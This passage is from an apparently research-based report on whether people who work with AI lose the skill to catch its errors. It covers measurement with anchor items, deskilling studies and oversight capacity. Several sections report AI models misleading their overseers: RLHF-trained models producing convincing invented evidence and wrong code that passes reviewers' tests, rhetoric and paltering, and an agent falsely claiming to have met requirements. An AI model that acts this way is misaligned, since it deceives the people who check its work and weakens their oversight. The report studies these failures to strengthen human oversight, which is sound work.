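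The models became barely more accurate, but evaluators approved their work more often. For programs, approvals rose by 14.3 percentage points and wrong judgements by 14.4, so nearly all of the extra approvals must have been for incorrect programs. The evaluators hadn't become lazier, since they spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

The errors themselves had changed. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and people found its invented evidence more convincing. The programming model's wrong programs had typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training some passed every test the evaluator wrote. The wrong programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes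 that people look for first.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found serious problems with the training. The software had cut the passages so short that about 87% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that predicted ratings never received the passage. The question-answering model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, but it could still learn to be persuasive. The software also cut short roughly a third of the programming problems.

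Chandna and colleagues repeated the training on general preferences with full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that the model was learning to mislead. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the other two versions. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has happened in real products.

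Their criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, but it does less to weaken the result that matters for a study of deskilling. The same people judged both versions of the model in the same period, so a loss of skill can't explain why they missed 18 to 24 percentage points more errors. A change in the model was enough to cause the increase, even if that change came from a flaw in the training.

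### Evidence on newer models

Later studies are consistent with this, but none repeats the comparison. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On one of its benchmarks, the training also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). The experiment did not measure whether people noticed the misleading language.

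Even without assistance, Shi and colleagues' raters did much worse on the items that recent Sonnet or Gemini models got wrong than on the whole set. Current models' mistakes therefore fall largely on questions that people also find hard. But the raters answered the questions themselves instead of checking a model's answers, and Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that models did badly on. The results don't show that errors have become harder to spot from one generation of models to the next.

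An organisation can't look up how much harder its own AI's errors have become. It has to measure that with its own reviewers.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, describes the chance that a person gets a test item right. Applied to planted errors, it is:

P(catch) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Each reviewer has an ability and each error has a difficulty, measured on the same scale. When the two are equal, the reviewer has a 50% chance of catching the error. The chance is 73% if ability is one unit above difficulty and 27% if it is one unit below.

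Suppose the caseworkers have an ability of 1 in the first January and the errors have a difficulty of 0, which gives the 73%. A year later, the caseworkers' ability is 0.5 and the new errors have a difficulty of 0.5, which gives the 50%.

The office can't see those numbers. It can only work out from its two scores that the gap between ability and difficulty has shrunk from 1 to 0. The scores would be the same if the caseworkers had lost one unit of ability and the errors were no harder, or if the errors were one unit harder and the caseworkers had lost no ability. Giving the same caseworkers more of the new errors wouldn't show which had happened, because the formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty.

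To separate the two causes, the office has to hold one of them still. It can hold difficulty still with anchor items, which are test items of known difficulty that it reuses on each test date. Here they are errors from the first test. It can hold ability still by giving the new errors to unexposed reviewers, who are as able as the caseworkers were at the start but haven't worked with the AI. With both, it can fill in a two-by-two table at the second test:

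| | Old errors (difficulty 0) | New errors (difficulty 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Unexposed reviewers (ability 1) | 73% | 62% |
| Exposed reviewers (ability 0.5) | 62% | 50% |

The exposed caseworkers catch 62% of the old errors, down from 73% a year earlier. The formula gives 62% when ability is 0.5 higher than difficulty, so they have lost half a unit of ability. The unexposed reviewers catch 62% of the new errors, so the new errors are half a unit harder than the old ones. Lower ability and harder errors each account for half of the change on the model's scale.

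In percentage points, the split depends on the order in which the office counts the two changes. The loss of ability accounts for 10.9 points if counted first and 12.2 if counted second. The starting score matters too, since a half-unit loss of ability lowers it by about 11 points for someone who starts at 73%, but by only 3 for someone who starts at 95%. Comparing groups on the model's scale avoids concluding that a group kept its skill when its score barely fell because the test was easy.

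### What the table assumes

The comparison works only if the two groups had the same ability before one of them started using the AI. The top left cell is a partial check of this. If the unexposed reviewers catch 73% of the old errors, as the caseworkers once did, they are probably a fair comparison, and the old errors are probably as hard to spot as before.

Both groups must also be equally ready to flag a draft, because every catch counts as ability in this simple form of the model. To check this, the office should compare false alarms in all four cells, including clean old drafts with the old errors and clean new drafts with the new errors.

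The test conditions also need to stay the same, including the time allowed and the share of drafts that contain errors. That share matters because people miss more errors when errors are rare, and errors become rarer as the AI improves. The tester should also choose the new errors the same way as the old ones. If she took the first set from complaints and the second from a close audit, the second would be harder to spot even if the AI had not changed.

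Finally, the model assumes that the new errors are harder by the same amount for everyone. The bottom right cell tests this. If the exposed reviewers catch about 50% of the new errors, the two losses add together.

The office also needs enough reviewers. If 30 reviewers in each group see eight old errors and eight new ones, the difference between two cells has a standard error of about 0.2 units, which is just precise enough to detect a half-unit change. This calculation treats every judgement as independent, so a real study would need more reviewers. It also doesn't account for how well the eight new errors represent the new model's mistakes in general. Success varied widely between tasks in the coding-agent study, so a different eight errors could give a different result.

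### When anchor items stop working

Caseworkers may remember the anchor items or tell each other about them. If the exposed caseworkers catch 73% of the old errors for either reason, the office will conclude that nobody has lost any skill and that harder errors explain the whole drop. The office should keep the anchor items secret and hold some back for later dates.

Reviewers' answers can reveal that an anchor item has leaked. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses the Rasch model to find faulty questions in tests of AI models. If the Rasch model holds, test-takers who get one item right should be more likely to get any other item right, so an item that breaks this pattern is suspect. At the benefits office, the tester should look closely at any anchor item that weak reviewers suddenly catch as often as strong ones do.

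Anchor items can also go out of date. If the government changes the appeal deadline from 14 days to 30, a planted "30 days" is no longer an error. Old drafts may also read clumsily beside the new model's, which could make reviewers suspicious of them for reasons unrelated to the error.

Reviewers may also sensibly stop looking for mistakes that the AI no longer makes. If the new model never misspells a name, Marta may stop checking names. She'll then miss the anchor item with a misspelled name, and the office will record a loss of ability, although she may have moved her attention to where it is more useful. Reporting results separately for each kind of error would reveal this.

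The office can replace the anchor items gradually. Each test could keep half of the errors from the previous test and add new ones, which become the anchors for the next test. But any mistake in linking two tests carries over to later tests, so after several years the office will be less sure that it is still measuring on the same scale.

### When the comparison group runs out

Once the AI is in general use, the people without exposure to it are mostly new recruits, retired caseworkers, and people who refuse to use it. Recruits may never have learned the rules, retired caseworkers may be out of practice, and people who refuse to use the AI may be unusually suspicious of its drafts.

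Suppose the unexposed group consists of recruits with an ability of 0.5. They will catch 62% of the old errors and 50% of the new ones, the same as the exposed caseworkers. An office that compared only the two groups would wrongly conclude that using the AI had done no harm. The caseworkers' own earlier score of 73% on the same anchor items shows that they have become worse at catching errors.

A stepped-wedge rollout temporarily provides a better comparison group, since the teams still waiting for the tool differ from the others only in when they get it. Once every team has the tool, the office could borrow caseworkers from another office that applies the same rules but hasn't adopted the AI.

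An AI reviewer can't replace the unexposed group. If the model version is fixed, its ability doesn't decline over time, but the errors that are hard for a model aren't always hard for people. The two sets of errors overlapped only partly in Shi and colleagues' data.

### When people lose skill only on new errors

If the exposed caseworkers catch 40% of the new errors instead of the expected 50%, and the other three cells stay the same, they have lost 0.5 units on old errors and about 0.9 on new ones. The extra 0.4 can't be attributed to the reviewers alone or the errors alone.

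This could happen if the new model cites regulations that don't exist. Caseworkers who write their own letters look up regulations every day and would notice, but Marta no longer opens the rulebook. Catching the old errors didn't require the rulebook, so the anchor items don't measure this part of her decline.

People who use the AI every day may instead have learned the new patterns in its output and do better on its latest mistakes than the table predicts. In either case, the office should report all four cells rather than force the result into two shares.

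An interaction like this is also the hardest result to establish, because its estimate combines the noise from all four cells. With 30 reviewers in each group, an estimated extra loss of 0.4 units would have a standard error of about 0.27. To have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of that size, the office would need more than 100 reviewers in each group, which most offices don't have.

### Changes in the display

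How software presents the AI's work can also affect how people check it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied this with an AI agent that uses a web browser to answer questions. Reviewers see a trace, a record of the agent's steps with screenshots and short explanations.

In a first study, 12 people used the agent themselves. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong result. In the most common error, the agent estimated the youth price because it couldn't find it, and only three of the six people affected noticed. Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive.

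The team then built a display that listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick, question mark or cross beside each. It also listed the agent's assumptions and linked each entry to the relevant step. In a controlled study, 12 other people each judged eight answers from an agent running on GPT-5, four with the ordinary trace and four with the new display. Half the answers were wrong.

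| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy comes from two judgements out of 48. The averages in the paper imply that these two extra correct judgements came from fewer false alarms, and that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. However, participants were more confident in their judgement when they missed an error with the new display.

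The other effects are also uncertain because there were so few participants. The interval for time is compatible with no effect, and the one for confidence only just excludes it. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Still, a plausible reason for the extra confidence is that the ticks were based on the agent's own account of its work, so the display showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement.

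In an earlier experiment by the same team, people correctly judged 39% of wrong answers displayed with a flowchart and 65% of those displayed with a list of requirements and assumptions. But each design was tested on different tasks, with only two wrong answers per design, so either the display or the difficulty of the tasks could explain the gap.

Suppliers often change the model and the screen in the same update. If the benefits office shows its anchor items only on the new screen, a lower score could reflect the layout instead of lost skill. The office should show each caseworker half of the anchor items on the old screen and half on the new one, with the split chosen at random for each caseworker. Unexposed reviewers need time to practise with both screens. Otherwise, unfamiliarity with the software will lower their scores and make the exposed caseworkers' decline look smaller than it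 is.

### What the office should do about each cause

In the example, retraining could at best restore the caseworkers' ability to 1. They would then catch 62% of the new errors, not 73%. To catch 73% again through training alone, they would need an ability of 1.5, which is higher than they had before the AI was introduced.

The office would have to make up the rest by making the errors easier to catch. It could show the source of each date and payment beside the draft, allow more time for long letters, or add an automatic check for the errors that people miss most. A second reviewer would also help. If two people each catch 62% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 86%. But they will tend to miss the same difficult errors, so the real figure would be lower.

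If the exposed caseworkers do unusually badly only on new errors, they need practice with those errors more than general practice at writing letters. If the screen causes the problem, the office can ask the supplier to change it, which is probably cheaper than retraining everyone.

None of these explanations settles whether applicants are worse off. Suppose the old model made an error in 50 of every 1,000 letters and the new one does so in 20. When caseworkers caught 73% of errors, about 13 faulty letters in every 1,000 reached applicants. Now caseworkers catch 50%, and 10 faulty letters get through. The office might reasonably keep the new model and still retrain its staff, particularly if the remaining errors are the ones that stop someone's payments.

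## What studies have found about AI use and later error detection

Retraining the caseworkers makes sense only if using the AI has made them worse at checking its output, and there is little direct evidence on whether that happens. No existing study combines planted errors in AI output, repeated tests over months, and a comparison group.

Dissanayake and colleagues' coding-agent study measured the relevant outcome, since participants had to catch defects in AI-written code. Experience with agents had no clear association with success. However, the study did not randomly assign that experience. If heavy users were better programmers to begin with, their skill could have hidden a decline in their ability to detect errors caused by using agents.

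### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial in which 52 programmers learned Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before, though more than half had been coding for at least seven years. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution if asked. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

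The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, so the second average may have been nearer 65%. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is uncertain. A rough calculation from the reported effect size gives a range of 4 to 27 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be due to chance.

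The quiz had three kinds of question: debugging (finding and diagnosing errors in code), reading code, and understanding concepts. The gap was largest on debugging. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI had more practice with errors. Those programmers ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and had to work out how to fix them.

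The debugging result is the trial's closest measure of error detection, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the overall result. Shen and Tamkin had not planned the comparison in advance, and the quiz had only 14 questions across three kinds, an average of fewer than five each. The gap was smallest on reading code, which is also part of checking. The quiz had no questions on writing code, because the researchers didn't want syntax errors to affect the scores, so the trial can't show whether checking code suffered more than writing it.

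The trial also concerns learning a skill rather than losing one. Nobody in it knew Trio beforehand, so the participants were like Joe, who learned his job with the AI already there, and not like Marta. They took the quiz straight after the tasks, and Anthropic acknowledges that the trial doesn't show whether such a quiz predicts long-term skill.

The AI group's scores varied a great deal with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 people into six styles:

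| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Began with questions, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
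| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The people who left the checking to the AI did worst, which fits the idea that people learn to find errors by finding their own. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who kept asking it to fix their code may have been struggling anyway. The top score comes from two people. Typing out the AI's code by hand, which takes longer than pasting it, made no notable difference to the quiz score.

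Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to do more harm than a chat assistant because agents require even less from the user. That is plausible, but their trial didn't test it.

In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, about 35% and 25% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, even after the researchers made the instructions stricter. Shen and Tamkin solved this by moving to a platform that let them record people's screens. An employer running a year-long trial could hardly do that, and if the comparison group secretly uses AI, any harm from it will look smaller than it is.

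### Judging news after using a chatbot

Rani and colleagues followed people for longer but had no comparison group. Their participants got worse over four weeks at spotting fabricated news on their own, though the decline was clear only in tests taken right after a session with the chatbot.

The chatbot in that study made almost no mistakes for participants to catch, because the researchers had tested it on 55 news items beforehand and removed the six it classified wrongly. Participants therefore had good reason to agree with it. They changed their answer in 81% of the conversations they began with a wrong answer and kept it in 99% of those they began with a right one. The researchers also used keywords to count expressions of agreement, which became more common over the four weeks.

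Participants' accounts did not reliably reflect what they had learned. Eighteen of the 67 were sceptical of the chatbot at first but came to trust it, and one of these said they had learned from it how to check sources. But the group as a whole got no better at judging news without help.

There was some sign that the style of the conversation mattered, as in the programming trial. People tended to do better afterwards on fabricated items when the chatbot had asked guiding questions (a correlation of 0.29). But Rani and colleagues examined many conversational strategies against several outcomes, so some correlations of that size would appear by chance.

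### Repeating an AI's errors after it is gone

People may also learn an AI's mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which participants judged whether tissue samples showed signs of an invented disease. The task was easy because the answer depended only on which of two colours of cell was more common. But an AI that kept making the same kind of mistake led participants into errors they would have avoided alone, and they continued to make those errors after the AI was removed.

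This is mis-skilling. Suppose the benefits office's AI keeps giving the appeal deadline as 30 days when the rule is 14, and Marta comes to believe that 30 is right. She will approve the faulty drafts. If a new model then gets the deadline right, she may flag its correct drafts as wrong. She would have fewer hits and more false alarms, but only on appeal deadlines. A test would show both changes only if its correct drafts covered the same rules as its faulty ones.

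In new experiments, Vicente and Matute tested whether warnings prevent this. Participants classified 60 samples, most of them with help from a biased AI, and then 25 more without its help.

In the first experiment, the researchers told some of the 175 students that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, told others that it was right 80% of the time, and told the rest nothing about its accuracy. The two statements mean the same thing, but emphasising the errors did more to stop people following wrong suggestions and repeating the mistakes later. In the second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning that AI can be mistaken or biased also reduced how often people later repeated the AI's mistakes.

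The third experiment included 78 people who never had the AI's help. The warning gave the AI users some protection, but they still made more errors than this group. Whether the AI's mistakes were false positives or false negatives made no significant difference.

So a warning helps, but it doesn't remove the problem. In Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment, telling students to double-check the alerts was not enough either. The exact wording may matter less than the first experiment suggests. Vicente and Matute cite work by Kim and Song in which people accepted less of an AI's advice after hearing either that its error rate was 20% or that its accuracy was 80%.

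These were short experiments with a made-up disease, so participants had no long-practised skill to lose. A warning might also wear off at work after someone has seen the AI be right several hundred times. The one report from real practice is a case study by Kwong and colleagues, described by Vicente and Matute. In it, a group of clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions, perhaps because they had picked up its criteria without meaning to.

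The samples that people classified alone measured how well they could do the task themselves, not how well they could check the AI's work. The two are closely related here, since someone who has adopted the AI's mistake has no reason to object to it. But nobody reviewed AI output in the second phase, so the experiments can't show how many of the AI's errors people would have accepted.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

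In the Polish colonoscopy study mentioned earlier, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at clinics that introduced AI tools to mark possible polyps on the screen during examinations. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the study covered 1,443 colonoscopies that the doctors did without AI. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before the clinics introduced the tools and in 22.4% afterwards.

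*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* summarises several objections from critics. The first is that patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The reported odds ratio is 0.69, while the raw percentages give 0.73, so the analysis presumably adjusted for some differences between patients. But it could only adjust for differences the researchers had recorded.

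The study also didn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the instrument (the withdrawal time). If they had started to hurry, they might have found fewer adenomas without having lost any skill, and a clinic would respond by asking them to slow down.

The number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths, both secondary outcomes, did not fall significantly. The critics find this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. Their objection is fair for adenomas per colonoscopy, which should usually move with the main outcome. It is weaker for advanced growths, because these are less common and a study of this size could easily miss a decline.

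#### A Norwegian study that found no decline

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

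| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Differences in who did the examinations explain almost all of the improvement that the inexperienced doctors appeared to keep. The three doctors with the lowest starting rates did only 56 of the 476 examinations in the last phase. If each of the seven doctors had kept their starting rate, the group's rate would still have risen to 35.8%.

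A change in the mix of patients can have the same effect, which is why the critics' first objection to Budzyń and colleagues matters. In the first two phases of the Norwegian study, doctors found a polyp in 56% of patients who came for surveillance after an earlier polyp or cancer, but in 30% of those who came because of symptoms. If a clinic replaced 22 of every 100 patients, going from 40 surveillance patients to 18 and seeing patients with symptoms instead, its detection rate would fall by about six percentage points with no change in the doctors' skill.

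The Norwegian result is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12, which is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. The study also had no comparison group, so the inexperienced doctors' normal learning could have hidden some harm from the AI.

The two studies also tested people at different times. Budzyń and colleagues looked at examinations done without AI during a period when the doctors were still using it for other patients. Pedersen and colleagues looked at examinations done after the doctors no longer had the AI, and suggest that deskilling may be temporary. Most doctors did dozens of examinations in that last phase, enough to get back into practice, so an average over the whole phase could hide an initial drop in performance. Budzyń and colleagues' timing is more relevant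 to an office like Marta's, where the AI stays.

A third study, the three-year project by Okumura and colleagues described earlier, had AI in half of the examination rooms. According to Pedersen and colleagues, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. They add that doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which is also a problem for their own study.

#### Finding polyps and finding the AI's mistakes

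All three studies measured whether doctors could find growths without the AI. To measure whether doctors catch the AI's mistakes, researchers would have to leave it on. If the AI marked 90 of 100 polyps, for example, they would count how many of the other 10 the doctor found and measure how often the doctor correctly dismissed a mark on healthy tissue.

The ability to detect polyps unaided overlaps with the ability to check the AI. A doctor who can no longer recognise a polyp won't find the ones the AI leaves unmarked, so a real fall in unaided detection would make checking worse too. But a doctor could do well with the AI off and still miss unmarked polyps with it on. The British breast-screening readers described earlier showed a similar pattern with cancers their software had missed. Pedersen and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes moved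 less across the screen when the AI was on. If people search less of the image, they are less likely to see what the AI has missed.

### What the evidence supports

The table lists the studies with the most direct outcomes first. It leaves out experiments, such as the one by Dratsch and colleagues, that measured how people respond to wrong advice while it is in front of them.

| Study | AI use before the test | Outcome | Comparison group | Result |
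|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Past experience with coding agents | Checking AI output | People with less experience, not randomised | No clear association |
| Shen and Tamkin | Up to 35 minutes | Finding errors in code, reading code and understanding concepts | Randomised group without AI | About 15 points lower with AI, with the largest gap on debugging |
| Rani and colleagues | Three sessions over four weeks | Finding targets (fabricated news) | None | 15.3 points lower straight after AI use; no significant fall before it |
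| Vicente and Matute | 60 images | Producing (classifying images) | Randomised groups with and without a warning; one experiment had a group without AI | Warnings reduced inherited errors; warned AI users still made more errors than people without AI |
| Budzyń and colleagues | About three months | Finding targets (adenomas) | None | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 69 to 312 examinations per doctor | Finding targets (polyps) | None | No significant change |
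| Okumura and colleagues | Three years | Finding targets (adenomas) | No doctors without exposure to AI | No decline |

The best-supported claim is that people who use AI while learning something new can come away less able to find errors in that kind of work, at least in the short term. This probably depends on whether they use the AI to understand the work or only to get it done. The claim rests on one small randomised trial, whose most relevant result was not planned in advance.

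There is much weaker evidence that people who already had a skill become worse at checking. The three colonoscopy studies conflict on whether doctors lose any ability to find growths, and none of them tested whether doctors notice the AI's mistakes. A large, lasting and general loss now looks less likely than it did when Budzyń and colleagues' study was the only one. A moderate loss that lasts as long as people keep using the AI would be consistent with all three studies.

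These studies also do not show that the ability to check work declines faster than the ability to produce it. None of them measured both abilities in the same people before and after AI use, and neither did Casner and colleagues' study of pilots.

With small additions to their studies, several of the researchers could have measured how well people detect AI errors. Shen and Tamkin could have ended their session by asking participants to check a few AI-written Trio programs, some with planted bugs. Vicente and Matute could have shown people a last set of samples already labelled by the AI and asked which labels were wrong. In Norway, experts could have watched recordings from the phase with AI, counted the polyps the AI failed to mark, and checked how many of those the doctor had found.

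## What the scores can say about human oversight

Suppose the benefits office runs a good study and finds that, a year after the AI arrived, its caseworkers still catch 75% of planted errors and rarely flag a clean draft. The score supports the claim that these caseworkers can find these kinds of error under the conditions of the test. It isn't enough for the manager to announce that people are overseeing the AI, because oversight also depends on the factors in this table.

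| What oversight needs | How a good score could mislead |
|---|---|
| The right errors | The test had wrong deadlines, but the most harmful errors at work are missing doctors' notes |
| Enough time | Caseworkers had six minutes a letter in the test and have three at work |
| Access to evidence | Every test letter came with a complete file, but some real files arrive late |
| Authority to act | Marta flags a letter and her supervisor sends it anyway to meet a target |
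| A manageable volume | She reviewed 20 drafts in the test and reviews 150 a day at work |

The tester can deal with the first three by copying real working conditions. For volume, she has to plant errors in live work, as airports do, because a short session won't show how people check at the end of a busy week. A detection test doesn't measure authority, so the office would have to look up what happened to the drafts that Marta flagged.

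These needs are harder to meet when the AI is an agent. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent may delete files or make a payment without permission, so someone who reviews only its finished work may spot the mistake too late. An agent also produces intermediate steps faster than people can read them. Even a simple question, such as why it chose a particular tool, can be impossible to answer in practice. High scores on a test in which people judge finished outputs one at a time are therefore weak evidence that they could supervise an agent as it works.

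Counting reviewers is no substitute for testing them, partly because checking can involve several jobs. Gan and Gan give the example of ICLR, a machine-learning conference where reviewers assess papers and area chairs weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions rose by 60% and the number of reviewers more than doubled. But the number of area chairs rose by only 32%, so submissions per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1.

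### How a better checker can leave weaker reviewers

The score also depends on which tools the reviewers had. Verification capacity is the ability of an organisation's reviewers to detect a specified error when the usual automated check is missing. At the benefits office, that check might be the software that compares each draft with the applicant's file. Gan and Gan model why an organisation might sensibly let this ability decline as the software improves:

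1. Reviewers get evidence from three sources: what anyone could notice without training, their own trained skill, and the checker. Measured as d′², the three amounts add up.
2. More evidence means that reviewers catch more errors, but each extra unit usually helps less than the one before.
3. Skill fades without practice, and practice is expensive because people work more slowly than the software.
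4. The organisation therefore pays for practice only until a little more skill would cost more than the errors it prevents.
5. With a better checker, the organisation reaches that point at a lower level of skill.

The second step makes a large difference. For reviewers with a trained skill of 2.46 who wrongly flag 5% of clean items, one more unit of skill would, by the model's formula, raise the detection rate by about 11 percentage points without a checker. It would add only 2.3 points with the middle one of Gan and Gan's three checkers, and 0.1 with the best.

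The model assumes that nobody is careless, that managers foresee the loss of skill, and that their organisation bears the full cost of every error it misses. The table shows the results when managers choose the cheapest policy. These results come from a simulation with invented parameters, not from measurements of real reviewers.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
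|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, reviewers catch nearly every error until the checker fails. They then catch 21.5%, not far above the 12.6% that untrained people would catch. The organisation starts retraining at once, so most of the gap closes within ten periods.

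The table assumes that the checker fails after a long spell of normal work, which is the worst case. Reviewers with the best checker caught 28.2% of errors in the first period, averaged over all the simulated interruptions.

The best checker still prevents the most errors over the long run. The organisation that has it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest checker. During interruptions, however, the organisation with the best checker misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the other. An organisation that cares only about the total number of missed errors is better off with the best checker, despite the weak fallback.

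That advice assumes that errors are equally common whether or not the checker works, but they may be more common when it fails. For example, if the benefit rules change and nobody updates the AI or the checker, the AI will make more mistakes in the same weeks that the checker stops catching them.

An organisation also has less reason to maintain skill if other people suffer from its mistakes. When the simulated organisation with the middle checker bore only 30% of the harm, its reviewers caught 23% of errors, instead of 50%, at the start of an interruption. A benefits office is in a similar position, since the applicant is harmed when the office's mistake makes them miss the deadline to appeal.

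Planning also requires knowing how long interruptions last, which a supplier's figure for average availability doesn't show. A checker that is unavailable 20% of the time might fail for part of every day or for ten weeks in a row. Retraining might help during a ten-week interruption but can't help within a day.

### When the result doesn't hold

A better checker could make experience more valuable. If the checker reports only that a payment looks unusual, an experienced caseworker may be able to work out why when a beginner can't. Gan and Gan suggest testing this by measuring whether the checker raises d′² by more for people who already do well without it.

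A checker can also make skill more valuable when an organisation tolerates very few false alarms. A reviewer who may flag only 1% of clean drafts needs strong evidence to flag one, and weak evidence from a single source is seldom enough. By the model's formula, one unit of skill would raise an untrained person's detection rate by 8 points without a checker and by almost 10 with the weakest one. This happens only when the false-alarm rate is below about 2.3% and the detection rate is below one half. If untrained people with the checker already catch at least half of the errors, improving the checker still reduces the incentive to maintain skill.

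The predicted decline may also fail to appear if training cheaply replaces the lost practice, or if the skill in question hardly fades.

Finally, the model assumes that people know when the checker has stopped working. Real software might keep reporting "no problems" long after the rules have changed. Gan and Gan recommend regularly scoring the checker alone on new cases from current work, which could reveal the failure before anyone has reported it.

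### How much skill to keep in reserve

Retraining an office's caseworkers after the checker fails can't help with the letters they approve before the training takes effect. Gan and Gan calculate how much skill the organisation must already have when the interruption begins. In their example, it needs a skill of 1 throughout, people lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training first takes effect four periods after the interruption begins.

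| Skill at the start | First period | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 1.372 | 1.37 | 1.23 | 1.11 | 1.00 |

People lose skill three times before the last decision that the new training can't help with. The organisation therefore has to start with 1/0.9³ = 1.372, or 37% more than it needs. The general formula is:

starting skill = required skill / q^(L − 1)

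Again, q is the share of skill that survives each period, and L is the number of periods before new training takes effect. If training took eight periods instead of four, the organisation would need to start with 2.09.

To put the same calculation in terms of errors caught, suppose reviewers must still catch 50% of errors in the fourth period, with 5% false alarms. Given the model's figure for what untrained people can do, reviewers would need to catch about 60% when the checker fails. If they started at 50%, they would fall to 41% by the fourth period.

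Training that is already under way reduces the reserve people need. If it adds 0.1 each period, starting with 1 is enough, because the training replaces what people lose. The reserve can also be smaller if checking without the software keeps people in practice, or if qualified help arrives early.

This arithmetic holds whatever caused the loss of skill, and even if better checkers don't lead to weaker reviewers. But an office would need its own values for q and L. It can estimate L from how long new recruits take to become competent, but nobody appears to have published a value of q for people who review AI output.

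### Rules for reactor operators and pilots

Some professions already require people to stay in practice. US reactor operators, for example, must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter, as described earlier. *Subpart F*, in the US government's online regulations (eCFR), requires an operator who falls short to complete 40 hours of shift work under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before resuming their duties. All operators must also pass an operating test every year and a written examination during each requalification programme, which lasts at most two years.

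In the standard programme, operators practise at least every two years, on a simulator if necessary, for failures of equipment they rely on: a faulty automatic control system, the loss of part of the protective system and a failed nuclear instrument. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can approve a differently designed programme instead. These were the rules in August 2026, and they may change. The NRC's presentation *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) lists the regulations on operators' licences among those under revision.

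The rule for airline pilots is narrower. Under eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification*, a pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days, in the same type of aircraft or an approved simulator. A pilot who falls short must make three more under the supervision of a check pilot, including a takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine. The check pilot can ask for extra manoeuvres and must certify that the pilot is proficient.

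Some evidence supports requiring recent practice. Gan and Gan cite a study by Haslbeck and Hoermann of 126 randomly selected airline pilots. Recent flying was a better predictor than total experience of how well they flew a precision approach by hand.

But practice at landing doesn't guarantee skill at detecting faults. The pilots in Casner and colleagues' simulator study all worked for airlines, so they had presumably met this rule or a similar one. Three-quarters of them still followed a broken altimeter.

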